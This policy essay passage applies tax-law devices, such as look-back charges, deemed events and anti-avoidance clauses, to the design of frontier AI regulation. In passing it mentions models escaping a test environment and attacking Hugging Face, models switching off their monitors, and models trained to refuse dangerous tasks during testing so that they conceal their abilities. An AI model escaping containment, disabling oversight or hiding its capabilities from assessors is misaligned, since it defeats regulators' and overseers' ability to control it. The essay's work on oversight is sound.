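Periodic duties can also become routine. When a report is due every three months, the easiest way to write it is to change the dates on the last one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model is safe to use for coding as long as it has no internet access.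 If the developer connected it to the internet, the finding would lapse that day, even if the next audit was two months away.

A regulator can also make it harder to copy the last report by asking what has changed since then, and by checking a few answers thoroughly instead of all of them lightly. The missing survey answer in February was a small error, but an official who only recorded that the report arrived on time would not have found it.

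### What belongs on a schedule and what needs a gate

Periodic duties leave a delay between an event and the report of it, whichever reporting dates a rule sets. If something happens on a random day of the quarter, the next quarterly report is on average about 45 days away. That delay may be tolerable for a weak password policy, which the company can fix when the regulator complains, but it makes the report useless for an act that nobody can reverse.

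For each duty, a drafter can ask whether officials could still correct a problem if they didn't learn of it until the next report.

| Subject | Schedule or gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, loss and amount of internal use | Schedule | They change gradually, and the trend is as useful as any single figure |
| Security of model weights | Schedule, with surprise checks | Protection has to work every day, and no single event marks its start |
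| Monitoring of internal models | Continuous logs, with scheduled review | Problems can appear at any hour |
| Selling access to a model | Usually a schedule, plus a short check before launch | The developer can withdraw access, but some harm may already have happened |
| Publishing model weights | Gate | Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies |
| Giving a model live internet access or control over its own monitoring | Gate | A model that gets out or switches off its monitor may be hard to stop |

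Publishing weights is the clearest case for a gate. A developer can postpone the gate by not publishing, but this also postpones the irreversible act, so the delay does not harm the public. Critics usually object that open models help researchers, small companies and countries without a frontier developer, and that a gate would slow this work down. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them instead. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens that conclusion for the strongest models but not for the many open models well behind them. A gate could apply only to models above a capability threshold that the regulator reviews each year.

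The last row is less settled. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, no release had taken place, and no quarterly report could have prevented the attack. A check before a model first gets internet access might have prevented it, but developers connect models to new tools constantly, and a state official cannot approve every connection. The law could let the developer run this check itself, against written criteria, and have an outside assessor sample the results at the next visit.

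Periodic reporting can also speed up approval decisions. If a developer has filed capability scores and security reports every quarter, the official who decides whether it may publish a model's weights already has most of the information she needs and has to examine only what changed since the last report. The review might then take two weeks instead of three months. A developer that had filed late or vague reports would wait longer, so companies that hope to publish a model would have a commercial reason to file specific reports on time.

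## Keeping an event but removing the reward for delay

Quarterly reports require someone to measure a model every quarter, and a gate can delay a release. Legislators can instead keep the sale or release as the trigger and add a *look-back charge*, which falls due when the event occurs and is large enough to cancel the gain from having waited. The owner or developer still chooses when to sell or release.

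### Auerbach's formula

The obvious look-back charge is interest on the late tax. To calculate it, an official has to know when the gain arose, which nobody knows for a family business or a painting. *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation* (Auerbach, 1988) gives a formula for the charge that uses no past values, not even the purchase price.

Let *t* be the tax rate, *i* the return on a risk-free investment, *s* the number of years the owner held the asset and *A* the sale price. Pretend that the asset grew at the risk-free rate the whole time. It must then have been worth A × e^(−i·s) at the start. If the government had taxed the growth as it happened, the owner's money would have grown at only i(1 − t), and she would now have A × e^(−i·s) × e^(i(1−t)·s), which simplifies to A × e^(−t·i·s). The tax is the difference between that and the sale price:

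tax = (1 − e^(−t·i·s)) × A

This version assumes interest and tax build up continuously. If both build up once a year, the share of the price paid in tax is 1 − ((1 + i(1 − t)) / (1 + i))^s.

The earlier investor's $1 million of shares grew at 8% a year. If 8% is also the risk-free return and the tax rate is 20%, the charge after 20 years is 1 − (1.064/1.08)^20, or about 25.8% of the price. She pays $1.20 million instead of $732,000, and the extra $470,000 is what deferral was worth to her. She keeps $3.46 million, the same as under yearly taxation.

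If she waits one more year, the charge rises from 25.8% to about 26.9% of the price. If the shares grow by 8% that year, the amount she would keep after tax grows by 6.4%. If she sells and buys a safe investment that the government taxes every year, her money also grows by 6.4%. Her past gains don't affect this comparison, so they no longer give her a reason to delay selling. Under the ordinary tax, she needed a return of almost 8.7% from a new investment to justify switching after ten years, but now any return above 8% is enough.

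In practice, assets rarely grow at the risk-free rate. Auerbach replies that a sensible investor values a risky return at the risk-free rate, because the extra return she expects only compensates her for the risk. The formula therefore doesn't distort her decision to hold or sell, even if it gets her actual gains wrong.

The results can look strange in hindsight. Suppose two people each sell an asset for $1 million after 20 years. One paid $100,000 for it and the other paid $1.5 million. Both owe $258,000, although the second lost $500,000. Auerbach admits that this could be a political problem. He also proves that no other formula using only these four facts makes owners indifferent to waiting, so a legislator who wants to avoid taxing people who lost money needs more information.

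The charge never exceeds the sale price, so the seller can always pay it. But the scheme works only if the tax eventually falls due. Auerbach warns that if death still cancelled the tax, his scheme might make lock-in worse, because owners would have a larger tax bill to avoid by holding until death.

### Vickrey's running account

The economist William Vickrey had proposed a more literal scheme in 1939. The government would work out the tax on each year's actual gain, add interest to the unpaid balance and collect the total when the asset was sold. This matches yearly taxation exactly, whether the investment does well or badly, but officials need to know the asset's value every year.

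The tax owed can depend heavily on when the gain occurred. Suppose an asset gains $1 million over ten years, with a tax rate of 20% and interest of 6.4%. The owner owes $200,000 if the whole gain came in the tenth year, but about $350,000 if it came in the first.

Most later proposals fill the gap by assuming steady growth. In *Looking Back on Taxation of Capital Gains*, Parks gives the example of a $100,000 investment that grows at 5% for 25 years, with a tax rate of 23.8%. The ordinary tax on sale is $56,795, and the look-back charge adds $27,169, which leaves the investor with the same amount as yearly taxation would. Parks points out that the assumption fails when growth is uneven. If shares double in the first year and then grow slowly for several years, the formula treats part of the early gain as if it had come later, when it bears less interest, so some lock-in remains. Parks also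 objects that the charge would complicate the tax code and raise the tax on saving, though lawmakers could offset the higher tax with a lower rate.

### The choice for owners of foreign funds

The United States already imposes a charge like this on owners of *passive foreign investment companies*, foreign companies (often investment funds) that mainly hold investments or earn income from them. Without a special rule, an American could leave money in a foreign fund that paid nothing out and owe no tax until she sold her shares.

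The default rule in the tax code's *Treatment of Certain Passive Foreign Investment Companies* spreads the seller's gain evenly over every day she held the shares. She then owes tax on each earlier year's portion at that year's highest rate, plus interest. In the ten-year example above, the owner would owe about $269,000 under an even spread, regardless of when the gain came. That is $81,000 too little if the gain came in the first year and $69,000 too much if it came in the last.

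An owner can avoid this default by choosing to pay tax every year, either on her share of the fund's income, if the fund gives her the figures, or on the yearly change in the value of her shares, if they trade on a market. Owners who can get yearly figures have a reason to use them, and the default covers the rest, so Congress didn't have to decide which funds are too hard to value. Heirs generally don't get the usual reset of the shares' tax basis at death, so an owner cannot escape the charge by holding the shares for life.

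### The exit tax

Under Section 877A of the tax code, which Congress enacted in 2008, some people who give up American citizenship are taxed as if they had sold nearly everything they own the day before. The rule applies to anyone who has a net worth of at least $2 million or meets one of two other tests. They owe tax on the gain above an exemption, which began at $600,000 and rises with inflation. They can defer payment until they sell the assets, but only if they provide security and pay interest.

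This is a deemed event, like a constructive sale, but Congress chose it for a different reason. The government taxes the gain when someone renounces her citizenship because it is about to lose most of its power to tax her shares, even though renouncing is not equivalent to selling them.

### The same devices for AI

The table restates each device as an AI rule. "Extrapolation" marks an idea taken from tax that has no known precedent in an AI statute or bill.

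| Tax device | AI rule | What it would require | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey's running account | Developers keep records from the start of training and disclose them at release | Dated logs of staff use, access and test results; saved copies of the model | In force in the EU for documents on training and testing; the history of staff use is extrapolation |
| Auerbach's charge | Testing at release grows with the months of earlier staff use | The date staff use began, and a published scale | Extrapolation |
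| Foreign-fund choice | The developer either reports periodically or faces a heavier review later | A default review that costs more than the reports | Extrapolation |
| Constructive sale and exit tax | The law deems a model deployed after a set period of staff use, or just before it leaves the regulator's reach | A definition of staff use, and a count of days that continues across versions | Partly in force in California, which requires large developers to review their risk assessments before extensive internal use; the fixed period is extrapolation |
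| None | The developer gives notice when it plans a large run | A compute estimate before training | In force in the EU, within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold |

An AI rule needs the kind of records Vickrey's method requires, which developers can keep more easily than the owner of a family business could. Auerbach's formula can ignore the past because investors put a price on risk, but that shortcut does not work for AI. A test at release in October reveals little about what a model could do in March, when it had fewer safeguards and perhaps more access.

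An assessor can run a saved copy of an old model, whereas nobody can go back and value a business as it stood five years ago. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 terabytes, so twelve monthly copies would take up 72 terabytes and cost roughly $1,500 a month to store at $20 a terabyte. The developer would also have to save the software and tools the model used, since these affect what it could do. The main drawback is that every extra copy could be stolen, so a drafter should require offline storage.

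A regulator could require more testing at release the longer a developer has used a model internally. Suppose outside assessments cost $1 million a quarter and apply only to released models. A developer that uses a model internally for nine months before releasing it saves $3 million. Requiring an extra $3 million of testing at release, plus a little interest, would cancel the saving if release were certain. If the developer releases only half its models, the charge would have to be $6 million per released model to have the same expected cost. But because the charge applies only to released models, it gives the developer a new reason not to release the others. Auerbach saw the same problem with assets held until death.

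A testing requirement that grows with delay could also push a developer to release too early. An investor who sells her shares a month sooner does no harm, but a developer that launches early to avoid extra testing may leave faults unfixed. The scale should therefore count months when staff used the model for ordinary work, but not months of safety testing. Developers would argue about how to classify the months, as they already do with previews. The additional testing could also start while staff are still using the model, so it need not delay the launch.

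A rule could let developers choose between filing short confidential reports from the first day of staff use and filing nothing but accepting a full review of their records at release. Careful developers with good records would probably choose the reports. But a developer with no plans to release the model would choose the later review, which would never happen. The foreign-fund rules mostly avoid this problem because owners eventually sell and death doesn't erase the charge. An AI version needs a *backstop date*, when the duty applies even if the event has not occurred. The review could be due when the developer releases or retires the model, or after a year of staff use, whichever comes first.

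Under a deemed-deployment rule, 30 days of staff use would count as deployment, so a developer could use a model internally for only 30 days before its release report was due. The period has to be short because the models improve quickly. At the Fable line's recent pace, a 90-day period would allow a gain of nearly 6 points on Anthropic's index, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer could try to restart the count by replacing the model on day 29 with a slightly different one, so the count should continue for any later version built from the same weights or trained on the model's outputs.

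Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary precedent. It commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The company's regular risk reports must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally between reports still look reasonable. But the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. A statute should therefore count from the first day of staff use.

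The law could add another deemed event modeled on the exit tax. It could treat a model as deployed the day before its developer moves the weights to another country or transfers them to a company the law doesn't cover, since the regulator may be unable to demand anything afterward. New York has a similar rule that requires developers to renew their registration after a change of ownership, but renewal doesn't trigger an assessment of the model.

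### Triggers based on expectation

The EU's notice rule applies before a developer reaches the compute threshold, and California's law covers a company that "intends to use" enough compute to cross the state's threshold. Officials can check such plans against chip orders and budgets. Expectations about what AI will be able to do are much harder to check, as Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 showed.

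Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. In the policy's example, if effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost would also meet the threshold.

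*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed over two weeks. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that expected progress had met the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company had judged that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's overall pace.

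Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. Cotra concluded from METR's report on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and calculated that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation may well be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a rule that waits for several quarters of data would take effect too late to be much use. The evidence that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier is weaker. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

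Outsiders cannot check the November decision because the filing does not include which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had kept out of METR's public assessment. A statute that copied the policy's wording would have another gap, because a company that makes no forecasts could claim to expect nothing.

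A legislator could close that gap by requiring developers to submit a dated forecast with a probability every quarter. METR's October figures show why the probability matters. They put the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated loosely as a range of probabilities around the estimate, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is a little over a third. A rule that required a better-than-even chance of having crossed the threshold would not yet have applied, but one that required a one-in-four chance would have. The regulator could later compare each forecast with what happened and question a developer whose forecasts were always too low.

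How honestly a company declares its expectations probably also depends on what the declaration triggers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, until February 2026, Anthropic's policy would have stopped training at a certain capability unless the company could be certain that the AI was safe. An executive said such unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Under the present policy, meeting the research threshold doesn't halt training. It leads to security projects, alignment assessments, outside review of the company's risk reports, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats. There is no evidence that these milder consequences influenced the November decision, but a company has much less reason to resist a declaration that commits it to work it already planned than one that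 stops its training. Expectation triggers therefore suit preparation, such as keeping logs and booking assessors, because little is wasted if the forecast proves wrong.

Securities law may also have encouraged the disclosure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in the filing for such a sale can be sued. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A privately funded laboratory with no plans to list its shares would have had less reason to disclose anything.

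### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes an *automatability trigger*, under which a duty begins only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, but think both sides might accept this idea. The trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every company the law covers, whereas compute and revenue thresholds protect small companies by exempting them.

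One proposed example is a ban on exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute and either made a person without advanced training 50% more likely to engineer a pathogen successfully or halved the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the testing for this capability, which could be too expensive for small developers. The ban would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. To qualify, the test could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones and cost at most $10,000 per model. All these figures are placeholders.

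The 1% limit on misses could keep such a law from ever taking effect. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. Far fewer than 300 independent dangerous models exist, and nobody should build them for this purpose. The draft leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so a Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but one who disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by waiting for that proof.

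O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous ability may arrive before the tool that detects it, so the rule would start too late. They also warn that someone could use an automated test for pathogen skills to train a model in those skills. They expect the trigger to encourage companies to build compliance tools by creating a market for them. That is plausible for independent firms, but large developers are among those best placed to build the tools, and they would be subject to the duty once the tools existed. A drafter could limit this conflict of interest with a backstop date, so that the duty starts when the tool is ready or on January 1, 2029, whichever is earlier.

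Some duties will never meet an automatability test. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a mandatory six-month wait before a developer may distribute its strongest model's weights, which software cannot shorten. The test fits paperwork and routine evaluations much better. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so some reporting duties could probably pass such a test today.

### Can a later charge make up for earlier harm?

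The main objection to every look-back rule is that a later charge cannot undo a disaster, and money cannot always compensate for one. Auerbach's charge is always smaller than the asset's value, so the owner can pay it, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. The developer might also withdraw the model for good after a serious accident, and a charge due only on release would then never be owed.

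Engineers who know that an assessor will read March's logs in October have a reason to be careful in March. But that incentive depends on the October review being certain, and without a backstop date, the developer decides whether it happens. Deterrence also works poorly against accidents that the engineers don't foresee.

A backstop date can limit the harm that comes before any review. Suppose staff use a model for 180 days before release, and the law deems it deployed after 30 days. If the risk is the same every day, five sixths of it comes after the developer has had to report. But a new model may be most dangerous in its first days, when nobody yet knows how it behaves with real tools. If half the risk falls in the first ten days, more than half comes before the 30-day backstop takes effect.

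The attack on Hugging Face falls into that gap because OpenAI was still testing the models and staff may not have started using them. No look-back charge or 30-day rule would have prevented it, though a duty to keep records from the start of training would have preserved the agents' logs for investigators.

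## Writing and enforcing an anti-avoidance clause

However well a legislature chooses its triggers, some developer will find an unforeseen way to avoid them. An anti-avoidance rule lets officials disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a duty. Tax and merger law have used such rules for decades, with mixed success.

### Precise rules and open standards

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. A driver knows exactly what speed the limit allows, but she can obey it and still drive at 69 in thick fog. The standard would require her to slow down, though she can't be sure in advance what a court will consider dangerous.

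With a threshold of 10^26 operations, every developer knows exactly where to stop, which is both the rule's strength and its weakness. Loutinsky's *Gladwellian Taxation* explains that tax planners soon design their next scheme around a narrow rule, whereas a broad standard can cover a new scheme on the day it appears. The uncertainty of a broad standard is hardest on honest taxpayers. Someone selling a sham already knows it is a sham, but an ordinary business may not know whether choosing the cheaper of two genuine options will count as abuse.

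Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, argues for combining precise rules, which would settle the common cases, with a standard that would override them when a literal reading gave a perverse result. Drafters could then keep the rules short, because they wouldn't have to provide for every rare case. He was answering Peter Canellos, a tax lawyer who thought disclosure and penalties would be enough because courts could already recognise a sham. Weisbach doubted this. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the Supreme Court let a savings association deduct a loss after it swapped one group of mortgages for another that was economically the same. The deal was legal, so disclosure would not have stopped it.

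The same limit applies to AI. A confidential notice of training compute might show officials that a developer had divided a model's training between two companies. If the law allowed this, officials could only ask the legislature to change it.

### Putting the line where people won't cross it

Regulators will need an anti-avoidance standard less often if the underlying rule draws its line in the right place. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, argues for drawing lines between things that are poor substitutes for each other, so that few people will switch from one to the other to escape the tax.

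His main example is the line between corporations, whose profits the United States taxes twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxes once. The Treasury used to classify a business by four features, including centralised management and unlimited life. Lawyers could adjust these features easily. For example, the owners could give a partnership a limited life on paper and agree among themselves never to end it. Businesses paid for odd structures and the government collected little extra tax. In the 1990s the Treasury moved the line, roughly, to whether the public can trade shares in the business. Companies that need money from public investors cannot easily give up public trading, so fewer change their form to avoid the tax.

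Weisbach uses wheat and barley to show the loss a badly placed line can cause. Each sells for $1 a bushel, and people buy 100 bushels of each. If a 30% tax on wheat cuts wheat purchases to 50 bushels, the government collects $15. Consumers lose more than $15 because they also end up with barley they didn't want. Economists call the extra loss *deadweight loss*. If people regarded the two grains as identical, even a penny of tax would make everyone switch, and the government would collect nothing.

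Weisbach therefore generally favours taxing a borderline deal like its closest substitute, unless people could then easily move to another untaxed deal. This made him sceptical of the constructive sale rule, because he expected shareholders to avoid the new line about as easily as the old one.

By this test, any compute threshold is badly placed, because a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations produces nearly the same model as a run of 1.01 × 10^26. The line between selling access to a model and publishing its weights is much better placed, because a customer who needs to run the model on her own machines cannot make do with access over the internet.

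Weisbach's argument only partly applies to AI regulation, because it concerns raising money at the lowest cost. Congress can replace revenue lost to avoidance by raising a different tax, but a regulator cannot make up for missing a dangerous model by running extra tests on a safe one. The regulator may have to accept a line that causes some wasteful planning if no better line covers the danger.

### Three steps for closing a loophole

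Legislators often respond to an avoidance scheme with a rule aimed at that scheme alone. As the history of section 1260 showed, well-advised investors may then adjust their plans, while the rule complicates the law and catches unwary investors. Brennan and Schizer recommend three steps.

Legislators should first decide whether an avoidance scheme does enough harm to justify a rule, and how many harmless deals the rule would catch. They should then write an easy-to-apply filter that exempts clearly harmless deals, such as established commercial practices. Only the remaining deals should get a careful test, because careful tests take a lot of work.

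For hedge fund contracts, Brennan and Schizer propose a test that prices the risks and rewards the contract leaves out. If a contract tracks a $100 investment, holding it is very close to owning the investment when the missing risks and rewards are worth $3, but not when they are worth $40. Brennan and Schizer prefer this test to delta because temporary features, such as the coin toss described earlier, can change a contract's delta without changing its value much.

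A legislator could use the same steps for distilled models. The harm is serious if a small model retains most of a large one's hacking ability, but not if it only retains the ability to summarise emails. A cheap automated test could exempt the many models far behind the frontier. An assessor would then compare each remaining model with its source on the dangerous tasks, after any fine-tuning a user could do cheaply. Without this fine-tuning, a developer could train the model to refuse those tasks during the test, even though a few hours of further training would restore the ability.

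### Three clauses already in use

American law has at least three well-known clauses against avoidance, and they differ most in what someone has to prove.

| Clause | Test | Proof | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic substance doctrine in tax law | Did the deal meaningfully change the taxpayer's position, apart from federal income tax, and did she have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax? | The taxpayer loses if either answer is no | ACM Partnership, 1998 |
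| Merger notification, 16 CFR 801.90 | Did the parties use a device for the purpose of avoiding their duty to notify? | The government must show that purpose, and that the deal in substance required a notification | Edwards Lifesciences, 2026 |
| Ban on splitting cash transactions | Did someone split a transaction to escape a bank's duty to report cash above $10,000? | Prosecutors must show that she knew of the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but not that the money came from crime | Ratzlaf, 1994 |

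Courts developed the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. In the ACM case, Colgate-Palmolive wanted a loss to offset a large capital gain. It formed a partnership with a foreign bank's affiliate, which owed no American tax. The partnership bought $205 million of notes and sold most of them 24 days later for about what it had paid. Under a rule for sales with uncertain payments, it reported a large gain first, assigned mostly to the foreign partner, and large losses later, assigned mostly to Colgate. An appeals court disallowed about $85 million of the losses because the purchase and sale had changed almost nothing, but it allowed a smaller loss from a real fall in value. Weisbach points out that the transaction in *Cottage Savings* changed even less, yet that taxpayer won.

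The merger clause supports the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the notification law described earlier, which also makes companies wait before completing a deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) administers the notification rules. In one of the clause's examples, an owner sells twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days (FTC, 2010). Each contract is below the threshold, but officials would treat them as one $60 million sale.

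In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, bought JC Medical for $115 million plus later payments, when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million. It also invested $25 million in the seller. The FTC alleged that the purchase and the investment were one deal worth more than the threshold. Edwards and the seller agreed in 2026 to pay $12 million while denying any violation. BCLP's *The Perils of Ignoring the HSR Act* notes that the complaint cited an Edwards email saying the deal was designed to be below the threshold.

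A low price alone would not have broken the rule. In a statement about an earlier case against Canon and Toshiba, the FTC explained that someone who really buys less than the threshold amount commits no violation, even if she chose the amount to avoid a review. The statement also gave a useful test of purpose, which is whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate aim, to raise urgently needed cash before its financial year ended, but it could get the money in time only by skipping the waiting period. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would not have counted as avoidance.

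How far the clause reaches is disputed. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller rival, and hired many of its key staff. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires a filing. Senators Warren and Blumenthal suggested that this might be avoidance. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) argues that the deal was what it appeared to be, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. If that is right, the clause covers disguised purchases but not a different act that brings much the same benefit. Legislators who want to cover such an act would have to change the trigger itself.

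The cash rule shows why it matters what prosecutors must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay toward it. After learning that the casino would have to report the payment, he bought cheques for just under $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this within the year.

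The broader rule then caught many people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 investigations and found that the money came from a legal source in 91% of them. Congress limited these seizures in 2019. A rule against splitting AI training could go wrong in the same way if officials punished developers for dividing it without checking whether the law was meant to cover the combined model.

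### A clause for AI

The wording below is illustrative and comes from no existing bill.

1. In applying a threshold, officials shall treat a developer and its affiliates as one developer, and shall add together all their training that contributed to the same model.
2. If one of the main purposes of an arrangement is to avoid or delay a duty under this Act, officials shall disregard the arrangement and apply the Act to its substance.
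3. Under paragraph 2, officials may treat related training runs by different companies as one run, treat a model as released or as new whatever its developer calls it, and treat a model derived from another model's weights or outputs as a version of that model.
4. A purpose counts only if the benefit comes from avoiding or delaying the duty. Making a model cheaper or more efficient, ending a training run early and keeping a model unreleased are not avoidance in themselves.
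5. A developer may describe a planned arrangement and ask for a ruling. The regulator shall answer within 30 days, and the answer binds it while the facts remain as described.

Paragraph 1 is a precise rule that applies without proof of motive. It would cover the two sister companies described earlier that each did part of a model's training, because "affiliates" includes companies under common control. The words "contributed to the same model" keep ordinary research from triggering the rule. Without them, a company that ran a thousand separate experiments of 10^23 operations would reach the threshold without training a large model.

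Paragraph 2 covers arrangements with independent partners. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, pays an unrelated company to add another 10^25, and then takes the model back. If the partner contributed a skill the developer lacked, this is ordinary cooperation. If the partner only rented the same chips and ran the developer's code, officials could treat the work as one run. The word "delay" covers a developer that postpones the last stage of training to use the model before any duty applies.

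If the clause applies only when avoidance is the main purpose, a well-advised developer can usually offer some other reason for its conduct. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule for tax had a similar test until 2024, when Canada changed it to "one of the main purposes". The broader wording covers more innocent conduct, so paragraph 4 is necessary.

The power in paragraph 3 to disregard a developer's labels would cover a "research preview" that 5,000 customers pay to use in their own work, and a major new model that a developer calls a minor update to avoid filing a report. It should not affect a month of real testing by outside specialists or a small security fix. A separate deemed-deployment rule could cover long use by the developer's own staff.

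The clause is harder to apply to derived models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it internal, and releases only a distilled version that took 4 × 10^24. Paragraph 4 protects the developer if it chose the smaller model because it is much cheaper to run. Paragraph 2 applies if the larger model was ready for sale and the developer substituted the smaller one only to avoid a report. Since smaller models are nearly always cheaper to run, the clause would cover few distilled models. A legislator who wants to cover capable ones should name them in the trigger and use a filter and a comparison test.

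Paragraph 4 matters most when a developer makes training more efficient. Suppose a developer finds a method that reduces a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^25. At the prices used earlier, this saves about $56 million, which the developer would want even if no AI law existed. The developer may also be glad to avoid filing a report, but that does not make the method an avoidance device. An arrangement that makes training slower or more expensive deserves more suspicion, because escaping the law may be its only benefit.

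A developer that stops at 9.8 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law even with this clause, just as a buyer who pays slightly less than the merger threshold does. Graduated duties are a better remedy for this.

### Finding hidden arrangements

The Edwards case came to light partly by chance. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Obtains Record US$12 Million Penalty* explains that officials found the violation while investigating a separate deal. One day after buying JC Medical, Edwards had tried to buy its only competitor. If Edwards had stopped at one purchase, officials might never have read the email.

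Such emails may also become rarer. BCLP advises companies not to create documents that show an intent to avoid a filing. Officials therefore need to be able to infer a company's purpose from its actions. HSF Kramer lists several signs from past merger cases, including a middleman with no financial stake of its own, full payment before the filing, and ownership that changes hands once the government has approved the deal. In AI, a similar sign would be a partner that trains part of a model but keeps no right to use it.

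Officials can use registration to identify which developers to ask. The law should also require each developer to keep a dated record of its large runs, showing how many operations each run used, which models it drew on, and who paid for the chips. If a run ended just below a threshold, the developer should record why. An auditor could compare a sample of these records with invoices and computer logs, which would be harder for a developer to rewrite than a memo.

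Cloud companies could report their largest customers to officials. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If a customer rented 80 million chip-hours in six months and declared no large run, officials would know to ask how it used them. The customer may have broken no law, since running experiments and serving its own users also take chip time.

Reports on large computing clusters could miss a developer that uses many small ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a determined developer could spread a very large training run over sites too small for current registration proposals to cover. The extra cost makes this unattractive today, but stricter rules could change that. The conclusion relies on a simulation that goes well beyond the largest published experiments, so the exact costs are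 uncertain. Rahman recommends requiring clusters to register if they exceed a limit on either memory or computing power, and also recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Without these measures, an anti-avoidance clause would be little use against such a developer, because the regulator would not know there was an arrangement to disregard.

Employees are often the best source of information, so New York should add whistleblower protection to its law. Rahman points to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the same share would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career.

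Larger penalties would make rewards more attractive and waiting less so. The merger law's fines can reach $53,088 a day, according to the National Law Review, so a company that filed 180 days late could owe up to $9.6 million. Companies also need a reason to file complete reports. The largest penalty under the merger law was for allegedly withholding required documents, not for failing to file, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

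### Vagueness, research and expertise

The most common objection is that nobody can know in advance what a broad clause covers. Choi's *The substantive canons of tax law* describes how courts' anti-abuse tests led to inconsistency because they weighed many facts about the taxpayer and ignored the statute, though some judges considered it anyway. An AI clause should therefore tell judges to ask what the particular duty is for. If the duty is to report dangerous abilities, judges would ask whether the arrangement hid such an ability from the regulator.

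Advance rulings address much of the rest of this objection, and they are more practical for AI than for tax. If each of ten frontier developers asked for a ruling every quarter, the regulator would write only 40 a year. It could publish them without confidential details so that smaller companies could learn from them.

The regulator must also be able to withdraw its rulings. In a 2003 informal interpretation of the merger rules, FTC staff advised that special dividends could never be avoidance devices. FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* later withdrew that advice. A fair statute would apply a withdrawal only to future arrangements, protecting companies that had already relied on the ruling. It could also set lower penalties for companies that disclose the relevant facts. Under the economic substance doctrine, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed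 those facts and 40% if not.

Researchers may worry that an unusual experiment will look like avoidance. Safe harbours can protect most of them, for example by exempting academic work and any model trained with less than 10^24 operations in total. But developers can exploit a safe harbour, as owners of volatile shares did with collars, so the regulator should review each one regularly.

The danger to research also depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a drafter could use the broad clause for reporting duties and more precise wording for suspensions and criminal charges.

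The objection that the regulator may lack expertise is the hardest to answer. Courts have decided tax avoidance cases for about a century, whereas a new AI office may have only a few engineers. Britain's tax authority must consult an independent panel before it applies the general anti-abuse rule, and an AI office could do the same, though it would struggle to find experts with no ties to developers. The office could also require a developer to explain why it chose a more expensive arrangement, since the developer's own engineers would know the reason.

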